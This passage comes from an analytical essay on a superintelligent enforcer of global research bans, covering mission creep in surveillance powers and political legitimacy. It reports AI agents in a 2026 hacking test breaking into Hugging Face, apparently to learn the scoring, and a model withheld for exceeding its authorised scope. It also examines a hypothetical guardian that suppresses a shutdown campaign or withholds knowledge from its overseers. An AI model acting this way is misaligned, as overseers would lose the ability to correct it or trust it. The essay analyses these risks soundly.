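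This is why the agreement restricts research as well as training. It would ban work that makes general AI more capable or undermines the inspectors, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the prohibited work, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and spying. If the ban slowed progress from a threefold gain a year to a 20% gain, a hundredfold gain would take 25 years instead of four. The whole plan depends on the ban slowing progress that much, and whether it could is a guess.

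Enforcement starts with export controls and sanctions, and could escalate to other efforts to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a forbidden project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would go without some beneficial AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and investors would lose money. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but think the current race carries a greater risk of tyranny because a handful of people might end up controlling a superintelligence.

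They also warn that the plan has a deadline. If developers train a system that can largely automate AI research, the limits would have to cover running models as well as training them, which would be far more intrusive. Anthropic estimated in 2026 that Claude was already leading about a quarter of the company's research work, so this deadline may be close or already past.

*Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), proposes hard caps from the start on the computing power used both to train and to run AI, enforced partly by security features in the chips. It also proposes strict liability for developers whose systems combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, which would push companies towards "Tool AI" that is strong in only some of these respects. Its main measures do not include a ban on research. This makes the plan much easier to accept, but without a ban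 the caps would have to keep falling at the pace in the table.

### Why some bans can be narrow

People recognised the danger of mirror life at least ten years before anyone could make it, and they can define mirror life exactly. Nobody can define exactly when a larger AI model becomes dangerous, so a cautious ban has to include models well below that point. Physicists had less warning of the atomic bomb. In 1939 Szilard asked colleagues not to publish on chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway.

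A narrow ban also works only if dangerous and useful work use different methods. The 1946 consultants drew a line between safe and dangerous atomic activities and expected to keep moving it. The new US policy shows how hard it is to draw such a line in biology. It also bars funding for work that makes a pathogen more transmissible or changes which hosts it infects, if the harm could be serious, but these experiments use the ordinary techniques of infectious-disease research. Huxiu reports that 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy could be both too lax and too strict.

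The overlap is even greater in AI. A better training method for a model that designs proteins may work equally well for one that plans and writes code, so exceptions for narrow AI could allow a lot of progress on general AI.

Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* attributes the mirror-life halt to five conditions: the field agreed that nobody could contain the harm, no commercial money was at stake, the community was small, no state was racing to create mirror life first, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own work. AI meets few of these conditions. A superintelligence powerful enough to enforce a ban could do without most of them, but it would then be imposing the ban on thousands of researchers who did not accept it.

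### Could a superintelligence draw a narrower line?

Human regulators ban whole categories of research because they cannot examine every experiment. A superintelligence might read every research plan, allow nearly all tuberculosis research, and stop only one change to one gene. In AI research, it might identify which algorithms would contribute to general systems. This could allow most of the research that a broad ban would stop.

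However, a narrower ban needs closer surveillance. The Acheson–Lilienthal group wanted an international monopoly on uranium mining so that inspectors would not have to judge anyone's intentions. An enforcer that permits mining or virology and forbids only certain uses has to watch everyone who does either.

Stopping only the experiments that led to a catastrophic weapon would also reveal which ones they were, because anyone could propose thousands of experiments and see which ones the superintelligence refused. For each dangerous experiment, it could refuse another 99 at random, so that only 1% of refusals indicated a real danger, but it would then stop a hundred times as much research as necessary. It could also hardly explain its decisions without giving away the same information, so researchers would have no good way to appeal against a mistake.

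Alternatively, the superintelligence could do the risky research itself and publish only the safe results. For example, it might develop a vaccine and release the formula without revealing the modified viruses it used in testing. This could recover many of the benefits of forbidden research, and perhaps deliver them faster than human scientists would. The Authority proposed in 1946 would have done something similar with atomic explosives.

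Accidents could still happen if the superintelligence did the forbidden research itself. Adamala and colleagues' objection to containment applies to any laboratory that makes a mirror bacterium, whoever runs it. To avoid this danger, the superintelligence would have to rely on simulations or safer substitutes, which might not be good enough for some questions. If the forbidden subject were AI, doing the research could mean improving itself. Goertzel wanted to restrict self-improvement because it might change the system's goals.

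People could not easily check what the superintelligence withheld. It might withhold a discovery because publishing it would be dangerous, or because the discovery would help people control or replace the superintelligence. After a few generations, human scientists might no longer know enough to ask for the right things.

### Lost cures and the order of development

A ban on risky research can also lead to deaths. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports experts' fears that the US restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. In reply, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *Headwinds and harm*, asks for one example of dangerous gain-of-function research that helped to develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. This is a fair challenge to people who defend making viruses more dangerous, but it is less relevant to the suspended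 antibody and tuberculosis projects, which may never have been dangerous.

Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year. If a ban delayed by one year a treatment that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, over 100,000 more people would die. A one in 80,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to about the same number of expected deaths, before counting future generations. So a ban that removes even a small existential risk can be worthwhile despite doing great harm, but a ban that mostly stops harmless projects may not remove any existential risk.

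The loss grows if the ban never ends. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, and an enforcer that reliably stopped every risky line of research could gradually cause it. Scher and colleagues want their proposed halt to end once alignment researchers have had years of success and broadly agree on what works. But the agreement would forbid building the systems that worry them, so researchers would have to earn much of that record on weaker ones. Cautious governments could always say that the evidence was not yet good enough.

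Supporters of restraint reply that the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the overall speed of progress. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. If a new weapon is 10 years away and the defence against it is 15 years away, people would be exposed for 5 years. Halving the speed of all research would double the exposure to 10 years, because the weapon would arrive in 20 years and the defence in 30. Delaying only the weapon by 5 years, or finding the defence 5 years sooner, would eliminate the exposure.

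This is a strong argument against slowing everything equally, though a general slowdown would still give governments more time to prepare. A selective restriction can also be temporary, ending when the defence is ready. But regulators have to know in advance which technology is the weapon and which is the defence, and the same research may lead to both. In some cases, an adequate defence may never arrive. Adamala and colleagues doubt that any countermeasure could stop mirror bacteria from spreading through the wild, so a ban on making them would have to last as long as people were able to make them.

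## How security powers grow beyond their purpose

An enforcer that can stop dangerous research could use the same powers for other purposes. Mission creep is the growth of a power beyond the purpose it was granted for. The surveillance and search powers that governments adopted around 2001 are good cases to check for it, because politicians said what the powers were for and officials later had to publish some figures on their use.

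### Secret searches in the United States

American police who search a home normally have to tell the occupant. Section 213 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which became law six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, lets a judge delay that notice, initially for up to 30 days. The judge can do so if giving notice might lead a suspect to flee, destroy evidence or hurt someone. Officers can then enter while nobody is home, look around and leave. James Comey, a former deputy attorney general, said the power was for when it "really, really matters".

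Congress later required a yearly count. The first full year is in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Applications for Delayed-Notice Search Warrants and Extensions*, and later editions show how use grew:

| Year to September | New warrants requested | Extensions requested | Drug share of new warrants | Terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 419 | 271 | 72% | 6 warrants |
| 2014 | 7,627 | 5,243 | 78% | 28 warrants |
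| 2020 | 19,478 | 11,638 | 71% | Fewer than 250 investigations |

Terrorism accounted for 1.4% of new delayed-notice warrants in 2007 and, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 0.4% in 2014. The terrorism figure for 2020 comes from the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* (2021), and the other figures for that year come from the Administrative Office. New requests fell from 19,666 in the Administrative Office's 2021 report to 16,987 in its *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*. Drugs still accounted for 72% of the requests in the 2023 report.

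Section 213 of the USA PATRIOT Act covered every federal crime from the start, and two of the main court rulings on secret searches before 2001 were about suspected methamphetamine laboratories. The Justice Department said that the law merely wrote down existing practice, but Witmer-Rich (2014), in *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches*, replies that Congress chose the less demanding of at least two standards that courts had been using. So it seems more accurate to say that Congress used an emergency to put a method of drug policing on firmer legal ground than to describe this as mission creep, with a terrorism power spreading into drug cases.

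The counts probably overstate the growth too. Witmer-Rich warns that the counts mix searches of homes with GPS tracking, phone location and e-mail, and that some of these appear more often only because police now carry them out differently. Reporting by judges also expanded, from 48 federal districts for 2007 to all 94 for 2023.

### Phone records and foreign communications

The National Security Agency (NSA) went much further with section 215 of the same act, which let the FBI demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 a secret court let the NSA collect the records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, accepting that the records were relevant because some terrorists' calls would be among them. The public learned this only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the court's orders. A federal oversight board reported in 2014 that it had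 found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation.

Since 2008, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. The agencies reported about 89,000 targets for 2013, and KIOS's *Congress passes stopgap plan for controversial spy tool* (2026) puts the number at nearly 350,000 a year. Officials now defend the programme as a way to stop fentanyl and ransomware as well as terrorism (Grayer, *FISA*, 2026). The law has always covered foreign intelligence in general, so it is only partly fair for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, to call section 702 a temporary counter-terrorism power that spread to other uses (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Divided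 Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears*, 2026).

The objection is stronger when it comes to Americans. When they write to a target, their messages enter the database, and the FBI can then search for those messages without a warrant. The bureau ran around 3 million such searches in 2021, more than half of them in a single hacking investigation. A court opinion released in 2023 disclosed that one analyst had searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. After the FBI changed its systems and rules, searches fell to about 57,000 in 2023.

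### British councils

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 regulated many kinds of surveillance, some of which hundreds of local councils could use. In 2008 Poole Borough Council secretly followed a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. Newspapers called this an abuse of anti-terrorism law, although the act had never been limited to terrorism.

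The scandal was large given how little councils used the power. Sir Paul Kennedy, who reviewed access to phone and internet records, found that 123 councils had made 1,553 requests for them in 2008, about 0.3% of all requests in the country. But the councils' reasons were often trivial, and people were worried because they had not expected a power with such a serious justification to be used in school admissions.

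### Powers that governments gave up

A tribunal ruled against Poole council in 2010. Since 2012, councils in England and Wales have needed a magistrate's approval to watch people secretly, and they can do so only to investigate offences that can carry six months or more in prison or that involve selling alcohol or tobacco to children.

Section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000 let British police stop and search people in designated areas without suspecting them of anything. In the year to March 2010, police used it about 101,000 times, and none of those searches led to an arrest for terrorism. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the power in January 2010, ministers suspended it in July, and Parliament later replaced it with a narrower one. Police in Northern Ireland did not use the replacement in 2024, according to the UK government's *Northern Ireland Terrorism Legislation Annual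 Statistics 2024*.

In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records, and in 2020 it let section 215 lapse. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, though mainly because Democrats refused to renew it while Bill Pulte, known for attacking President Trump's opponents, was in line to become acting head of national intelligence. A three-year extension had seemed possible until Trump chose him (Michigan Public, 2026).

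These reversals show that security powers can shrink. But the three older ones took nine years or more, and each depended on someone outside the agency concerned: a leaker, the press, a tribunal or an international court. A singleton would have no international court above it, and might control potential leakers, the press and tribunals.

### What makes them grow

Scholars of surveillance call the same process function creep when it happens to a data system. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". Each step looks like a small extension of what the system already does, so nobody holds the debate that a new system would have prompted. By this definition, calling a change "creep" assumes agreement on the proper use, and people argue over section 213 because Congress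 and the public had different ideas of what that was.

Much of the growth in security powers comes from vague definitions. A broad reading of "relevant" turned a power to get particular records into a power to get nearly all of them. Section 44 let senior officers designate an area if they thought it "expedient" for preventing terrorism, and they kept the whole of London designated for years.

Unused capacity also attracts new uses. Collecting data is expensive, but searching it once more costs almost nothing, so refusing to search looks wasteful. Stewart Baker, a former NSA lawyer, argued before Congress in January 2026 that officials should not need a separate warrant to look at information they had already collected. An essay from the AI Now Institute argues that function creep is normal for algorithmic systems, because the ability to take on new functions is one of their core features.

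Secrecy prevents correction because people can't challenge a search they don't know about. The Congressional Research Service notes that such challenges have been rare even when people are notified. Secrecy also makes it difficult for legislators to tell whether a programme is useful.

Officials have their own reason to ask for more power, because they will face an inquiry if they miss an attack but probably not if they search a house unnecessarily. Judges refused only 73 of the 16,987 new secret-search requests in 2023. Prosecutors may bring only strong cases, so this doesn't prove that the judges were careless, but officials have little reason to hold back when so few requests are refused.

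Finally, states of emergency tend to persist. President Bush declared a national emergency on 14 September 2001, and presidents of both parties renewed it every year for more than two decades. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs proposed a general "ratchet" theory that governments expand in a crisis and shrink afterwards, but not to where they would otherwise have been. Agencies and their clients defend the new arrangements, and the public gets used to them.

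The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule dispute this theory as applied to civil liberties. They ask why government powers should only expand, and point out that Americans have often regained their freedoms after wars. Sweden is also a problem for Higgs's economic version, because it stayed out of both world wars but built a larger state than the United States did. The record since 2001 doesn't fully support either side. Secret searches multiplied long after the attacks, while suspicionless stops in Britain almost disappeared. This record supports a weaker claim, that powers tend to stay until someone with enough influence objects.

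### Which mechanisms a machine would inherit

Bostrom thinks a singleton could avoid some bureaucratic faults, including the tendency of bureaucracies to expand their own powers. He is right that an AI needn't care about budgets, promotion or blame. But developers could accidentally reproduce the fear of blame. If training penalised a missed attack a million times more heavily than a needless arrest, the AI would learn to arrest anyone with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being an attacker.

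Vague definitions would probably be a bigger problem with a superintelligent enforcer. The word "catastrophe" excludes minor crimes such as shoplifting, but almost anything can make a catastrophe slightly more likely. Encryption hides people who make pathogens, and a biology course trains a few people who might make them. A mandate to prevent catastrophe therefore has no clear limit, and a superintelligent system would find more of these connections than a human official could.

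The most troubling case is the guardian protecting itself. Suppose it lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.01% per century, and some citizens start a campaign to switch it off that has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding. The campaign raises the risk of extinction by about 1 in 100,000, or roughly 80,000 expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. A guardian that weighed only lives would have a strong reason to suppress the campaign, even though it would almost certainly fail. This reason would be stronger the more the guardian reduced the risk of extinction. Goertzel's goal of blocking any technology that threatens the Nanny's mission would build the same reasoning into the design.

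Unused capacity would tempt the people in charge to expand the system's use, even if the AI did not seek power. A network that can find a secret pathogen laboratory can also find murderers, tax evaders and dissidents. The panopticon Bostrom describes would pay for itself only if police also used it against ordinary crime. If the overseers of an aligned AI decide to expand its use, it will carry out the expansion very efficiently. Alignment prevents this only if the limits on the AI's power also bind its overseers.

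Secrecy and permanent emergency would also carry over to the guardian. It could not publish the dangerous knowledge behind many of its decisions, and existential security requires protection that never ends. If a century passed without catastrophe, the guardian might have prevented one or might not have been needed, and it might be impossible to find out which without switching it off.

### AI agents outside their authorised scope

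Events in 2026 provide some evidence about how well current AI systems respect limits. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and judged that it served mainly to find out how the test was scored. In September, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

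These cases show that a system can exceed its mandate without any desire to rule, simply because the extra step helps with its task. This is how one would expect trouble to start, given Omohundro's argument about useful resources. The cases also show that a leading developer could not yet reliably keep a system within its mandate.

These cases can't show that an aligned guardian would do the same, because an aligned guardian by definition keeps to the limits its overseers intend, and these systems did not. The July agents were also in an unusual setting, a test that asked them to hack. But the evidence does raise q, the chance that building an enforcer ends in disaster, because it makes it less likely that a system its builders call aligned really is. It is encouraging that OpenAI's tests caught the problem in GPT-6.1 Astra before release, though a more capable system might behave well only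 until its tests were over.

Mission creep in human agencies has mostly involved agents exceeding their limits, but the officials who used section 213 of the USA PATRIOT Act in drug cases stayed within the law. A perfectly obedient guardian could still expand its powers as those officials did, by applying a broad mandate exactly as written.

### Sunsets, lists and courts

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless legislators renew it, so critics can bargain over the renewal. Section 213 of the PATRIOT Act never had one, as the Congressional Research Service (2004) noted. Sixteen other provisions of the Act did, but according to a U.S. Senate report, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and gave new expiry dates only to section 215 and a rule on wiretaps. Section 215 expired in 2020, which suggests that the dates were worth keeping.

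The lapse of section 702 shows how weak a sunset clause can be. Collection will continue until March 2027, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027*. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported in November that supporters hoped to revive the power through the annual defence bill before a new Congress, which would probably reform it, took office. Guariglia (2026), in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*, objects that this avoids a proper debate. He writes for a campaign group, but the tactic does defeat much of the purpose of a sunset clause.

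A sunset clause for a guardian also conflicts with existential security. If people voted every ten years on whether to keep the guardian, and each vote had a 95% chance of renewing it, the guardian would have a 60% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years. If renewal were certain, the vote would be a formality. It would make more sense to let the guardian's basic powers continue and have any added powers expire quickly. Even this works only if the guardian cannot prevent the expiry, or reliably chooses not to.

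A narrow list of prohibited acts, such as making mirror bacteria, would give the mandate a clear limit that "prevent catastrophe" lacks, because outsiders could check each intervention against the list. Legislators can add to such a list, as they have to the list of crimes in the American wiretap law of 1968, but they have to do so openly. However, a list can't include dangers nobody has thought of, which are a large part of Bostrom's case for stronger governance. The mandate would also have to limit the guardian's methods, because a guardian with only one act to prevent could still search every home for it.

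Someone other than the guardian could decide what the list means. Courts have a mixed record in this role. The secret court that approved the phone-records programme heard only the government's side, and a federal appeals court that heard both sides rejected the secret court's reading of "relevant" in 2015. Judges now disagree about section 702 as well. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* describes a 2024 ruling that supported requiring warrants to search for Americans' messages, while the secret court has rejected that argument. Independence seems to help most when judges hear both sides and publish their reasons.

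A court supervising a superintelligence would get most of its evidence from the system it was judging. The court could use a second AI to check the first, but two systems trained in similar ways might make the same mistakes. It could also forbid the superintelligence to take any new kind of action without the judges' approval. The system would then have to hold back while the judges deliberated, but if a new danger left only a few hours to act, the delay could allow a catastrophe.

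## Who could authorize a superintelligence to enforce global rules

Courts can hold an enforcer to its limits only if somebody had the right to create it and set those limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* sets out a widely held distinction between merely effective authority and legitimate authority. A merely effective authority claims the right to rule and enough people go along with it, whereas a legitimate one has that right. A superintelligence that could defeat any army would easily become an effective authority, but it is much harder to see who could make it legitimate.

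*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) is the most explicit test of this question. Tony Rost runs an organisation that studies how people might govern advanced AI. He describes a fairly restrained superintelligent enforcer, without proposing to build it, and asks whether it could ever be legitimate under existing theories of government.

### A superintelligence with a limited mandate

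Rost calls his test case "bounded superintelligent authority" and gives it five defining conditions:

1. An AI system that is substantially more capable than any human or human institution, in most areas that matter to government, has a defined role within a layered system of government.
2. A constitution limits it to a specified domain, such as monitoring existential risk or checking that states comply with treaties.
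3. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything else.
4. Human institutions have constitutional means to constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve it.
5. Its authority has to be renewed at regular intervals.

He also assumes that the system at least tries to carry out its mandate. This arrangement is much milder than the Sysop or Goertzel's Nanny, so objections to it usually apply to those two as well.

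Rost then evaluates the arrangement on six dimensions. He first applies each one to an existing institution to see what makes it work among humans.

| Dimension | What it requires | Existing case | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People have good grounds to accept its right to rule | COMPAS, a secret risk formula that Wisconsin judges may consider in sentencing | Structural failure that needs new theory |
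| Accountability | It explains its decisions and faces penalties | Central banks | Fails for now, but better technology might help |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | The Roman dictator | Fails for now, though this is disputed |
| Non-domination | The governed can effectively contest what it does | The European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot | The right of EU national parliaments to object to draft laws | Structural failure that better institutions might repair |
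| Resilience | Government keeps working if it breaks down | Financial regulation since 2008 | Structural failure that better institutions might repair |

By a structural failure he means one that would remain however people built the system.

Central banks show how voters can delegate power to experts without losing control of it. Politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy for short-term gain, so many countries let an independent bank set interest rates. Politicians appoint the bank's leaders, who testify to the legislature, and the bank publishes minutes of its meetings. Legislators know less about monetary policy than central bankers do, but with help from their own economists they can tell whether inflation is on target.

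The Roman dictator is the closest historical parallel to a powerful agent that accepts correction. In an emergency the Senate could have a dictator appointed for at most six months, to preserve the constitution rather than change it. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks this worked because a dictator had only a limited advantage over other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would suffer if he refused. Those conditions later disappeared. Sulla, who had an army loyal to him, took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. A superintelligence would be at least as hard to remove as Caesar, so people would have to rely entirely on it having been built to step down.

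Rost thinks ordinary institutional design could help with two of the four structural failures. Subsidiarity fails because mandates tend to expand, and a system that outperformed every government would always have a good case for taking on more. Courts could enforce written limits on its mandate. Resilience fails because a single system is a single point of failure, and several AIs that checked one another might fix that. But he argues that nobody yet knows what success would look like for legitimacy and non-domination.

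### Why the checks would fail together

A central bank can be secretive about its reasoning and still have to answer to legislators, who can replace its leaders. The checks on it are largely independent, so one can make up for another. Rost's most original claim is that a superintelligence would remove this independence. People would need to evaluate what it was doing to accept its reasons, judge its performance or contest its decisions, so all three checks would fail together if they couldn't.

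If a government has three independent checks that each catch 80% of abuses, only 0.8% of abuses get past all three. But if the checks all rely on the same ability and fail in the same cases, 20% get past. Adding a fourth committee would make no difference if its members also had to rely on the system's account of what had happened.

Rost probably overstates how often this would happen. Finding something can take superhuman ability even when checking it does not. If the system reported a secret laboratory making mirror bacteria, inspectors could visit the address and check. Legislators could judge the system's decision without understanding how it found the laboratory. The checks would be much weaker if the system claimed that a line of research would lead to a catastrophic weapon in ten years, because the only way to verify this would be to allow the research. An enforcer that acted only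 on evidence people could check would be easier to hold to account, but it would miss some of the dangers that make a superintelligence seem necessary.

One might also object that Rost's premises guarantee his result. He takes his standards from democratic theory, which requires citizens to understand and challenge their rulers, and applies them to a ruler that he defines as beyond their understanding. He answers that the same standards give varied results for human institutions, since central banks largely meet the standard for accountability while algorithmic sentencing partly fails the one for legitimacy. This shows that the standards are useful for comparing human institutions, but not that they are right for a superintelligence. His other answer is better. He argues that applying the standards to a superintelligence reveals an assumption in the theories behind them, that rulers and ruled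 have roughly comparable minds, which nobody needed to state while all rulers were human.

Rost also considers a proposal inadequate if it fails on any one of the six dimensions, but admits that existing institutions don't fully satisfy them all. The UN Security Council would also fail by that standard.

### Reasons, expertise and masters

The political philosopher John Rawls held that power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, for reasons they can follow. Rost distinguishes two ways power can fail this standard. The COMPAS formula is opaque because its developer keeps it as a trade secret, and disclosure would fix that. A superintelligence might be incomprehensible even if people could inspect every step of its reasoning. By contrast, a diligent reader can understand a judge's 200-page opinion because judge and reader think in similar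 ways.

A follower of Rawls could reply that citizens need to endorse the constitution, not every decision made under it. People accept a drug regulator's approvals without understanding the statistics behind them. They could likewise endorse an enforcer's list of banned acts, its permitted methods and a right of appeal, all written in ordinary language. This answers much of the objection, but somebody still has to confirm that the system follows the constitution.

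David Estlund, another political philosopher, uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that someone who knows best has the right to give orders. A surgeon may be right that a patient needs an operation, but he has no right to operate if she refuses. Even an infallible superintelligence would therefore need another basis for its authority.

Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) includes an example that a supporter of enforcement could use. A flight attendant takes charge after a crash and orders passengers to help the injured. A passenger who refuses does wrong, and Estlund argues that the refusal doesn't free him from the attendant's authority. If refusing to help prevent human extinction were equally wrong, an enforcer might not need everyone's agreement. However, the attendant's authority ends when the passengers are safe, while an enforcer's would have to continue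 indefinitely. People would also disagree about whether an extinction risk was serious enough to justify the enforcer, whereas the passengers can see the wreckage.

Philip Pettit's objection applies even to an enforcer that everybody likes. He defines freedom as non-domination: nobody has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with you, whether or not they use it. A slave with a kind master may do as he pleases, but he is unfree because he depends on the master staying kind. For human institutions, the republican remedy is to narrow their powers or replace the officials. Rost argues that this remedy cannot work when the domination comes from the gap in ability between humans and a superintelligence.

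Supporters of an enforcer can reasonably reply to Pettit that in a world where pathogens or bombs are easy to make, every competent stranger would have uncontrolled power to kill you unless there were an enforcer. Pettit wants a state partly because it protects people from domination by other private parties, and an enforcer might reduce total domination in the same way.

People could also control a system more intelligent than they are if they could reliably cut off its power or computing hardware. So the failure on non-domination seems to depend a good deal on corrigibility, a problem Rost thinks technical progress might solve. The solution would have to make the system unable to resist shutdown, because people would still be at its mercy if it could resist and simply chose not to. Rost seems right that existing theory has no settled answer for a system that could resist but whose builders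 have given it a firm disposition to accept shutdown. Whoever held the shutdown controls would also gain a great deal of power over everyone else.

### The case from results

Joseph Raz's service conception of authority is more favourable to a superintelligent enforcer. It holds that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directions than by deciding for themselves. Airline pilots, for example, follow automatic collision warnings even when an air traffic controller tells them otherwise. They can't check the calculation in the few seconds available, but regulators can test the equipment and everyone can see whether aircraft collide. Everybody already has reason not to cause human extinction, so a system that reliably helped them avoid it might be legitimate even if nobody understood its reasoning.

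Raz restricts this to cases where people can judge the authority's performance for themselves. Some philosophers go further and hold that institutions are legitimate to the extent that they produce just outcomes. Rost considers this the strongest defence of AI government, but it needs someone independent to measure the outcomes. He worries that a superintelligence could influence the measures people used to judge it, and might be the only one able to tell whether those measures were any good.

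Survival is a very poor measure of an enforcer's performance over any period that people could wait for, even if nobody could misreport it. Suppose humanity has a 99% chance of surviving each century without an enforcer and a 99.99% chance with one. A century of survival would then be almost no evidence that the enforcer had helped. Even a thousand years of survival would be only about 1.1 times as likely with the enforcer as without it. People would have to judge the enforcer by its individual interventions, and only some of those would be easy to check.

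*Automatic Authorities* (2024) reaches a harsher conclusion than Rost's, that an all-powerful AI is extremely unlikely ever to be a justified authority, even if it is aligned, and so people should prevent the deployment of any such system. That conclusion follows if legitimacy matters more than anything an enforcer could achieve. But human institutions would still have to stop every country from deploying one, and to do that they would need worldwide enforcement powers of their own.

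### Five routes to authorization

Rost describes what a bounded authority would look like, but not how anyone would set it up. Five routes seem worth comparing.

| Route | Who decides | Who is left out | Can people withdraw consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure by the leading developer or state | One company or government | Nearly everyone | Only if those in control allow it |
| Treaty among great powers | A few governments | People in all other countries, and citizens with no say over their own government | A state could leave on paper, but not resume banned work |
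| UN mandate | The Security Council | People whose governments have no veto, or no seat at all | Yes, but one great power could block it |
| Global referendum | Adults who vote | Children, future generations and the outvoted | Only if there is another vote |
| Periodic renewal | Whoever holds the renewal vote | The same people as under the route it is attached to | Yes, if the system then steps down |

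In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) leave the most room for an actor to seize this authority. They list qualities that policy should have if superintelligence is coming, whatever one's political starting point. One is "conditional stabilization", which means that it may need to be feasible for "some actor or actors" to establish a singleton or impose intensive global surveillance if the world would otherwise suffer a catastrophic failure of coordination. They don't specify who the actor would be or who would decide that the condition had been met. Another quality is speed and decisiveness, including the ability to impose global arrangements much faster than states negotiate treaties. They add that slowing down AI would be an alternative, because it would give slower decision-making a chance to keep up.

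A third quality, universal benefit, is partly a response to the lack of consent. A little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk of creating a superintelligence, so Bostrom and colleagues think fairness requires that she also share the benefits. Sharing them would be better than ignoring her, but she would still have had no say in whether to take the risk.

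A seizure of power might become legitimate later. American occupiers largely wrote Japan's 1947 constitution, and most Japanese people have come to accept it. But the occupation ended in 1952, and Japanese voters have been able to choose their own governments and amend the constitution. A company or state that seized power through a superintelligence could claim the same justification only if it really gave up control.

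A treaty would be an improvement because more than one party would have to agree, but one between the United States and China would cover only about a fifth of the world's people. Treaties normally bind only the states that join them, and an enforcer that respected this would leave the rules unenforced in any country that refused. Withdrawal creates the same problem. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its departure in 2003. An enforcer couldn't let a departing state build whatever the treaty had banned.

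The UN could claim to speak for more of humanity. The Security Council can make decisions that bind every member if nine of its fifteen members vote in favour and none of the five permanent members uses its veto. Those five countries have about a quarter of the world's people and do not include India, the most populous country. The General Assembly gives each state one vote, so a two-thirds majority could represent less than a tenth of the world's population.

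The veto also makes it hard to set good terms for withdrawing a mandate. If a mandate has no end date, the Council needs a new resolution to end it, and a single permanent member can block that. This let the United States and Britain keep the 1990 sanctions on Iraq in force for years. If the mandate expires, as most peacekeeping mandates do, a single permanent member can end it by vetoing the renewal. One government could therefore keep the enforcer running against the wishes of all the others or shut it down, depending on whether its mandate had an end date.

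A global referendum would include the most people, though nobody has ever held one. It would exclude about 2.4 billion people under 18, and the count would be hard to trust in countries without free elections. If 60% of the world's adults voted yes, they would overrule more than two billion others, some of whom might object to the enforcer on religious or political grounds that no later vote could settle. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if digital minds gained the right to vote, anyone who could afford to copy them could create new voters.

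Periodic renewal can accompany any of these routes and is the only one designed for withdrawing consent. Its effect depends on who can end the mandate. Letting any one state end it would invite blackmail, but requiring a world majority could trap a large minority. The EU has a compromise that might be worth copying. If national parliaments with a third of the votes object that a draft law should be left to member states, the European Commission has to review it. Rost describes how twelve parliaments did this for the first time in 2012. The Commission withdrew the draft, though it could have gone ahead, and denied that their objection was the reason.

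Renewal votes may become less free. After a century under an enforcer, countries might have let their own inspection systems and defences decay. Voting against renewal could then be so dangerous that people would approve a system they disliked.

None of the five routes lets a dissenting country leave to live under its own rules, because a gap in coverage would defeat the purpose. People can at most give collective consent, which a large enough group can withdraw for everyone. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that legitimacy depends on conditional authorization among relative equals. This suggests that even collective consent could become meaningless, because authorization is no longer conditional if nobody feels qualified to reject a judgement that everyone regards as superintelligent.

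### What would count as public agreement

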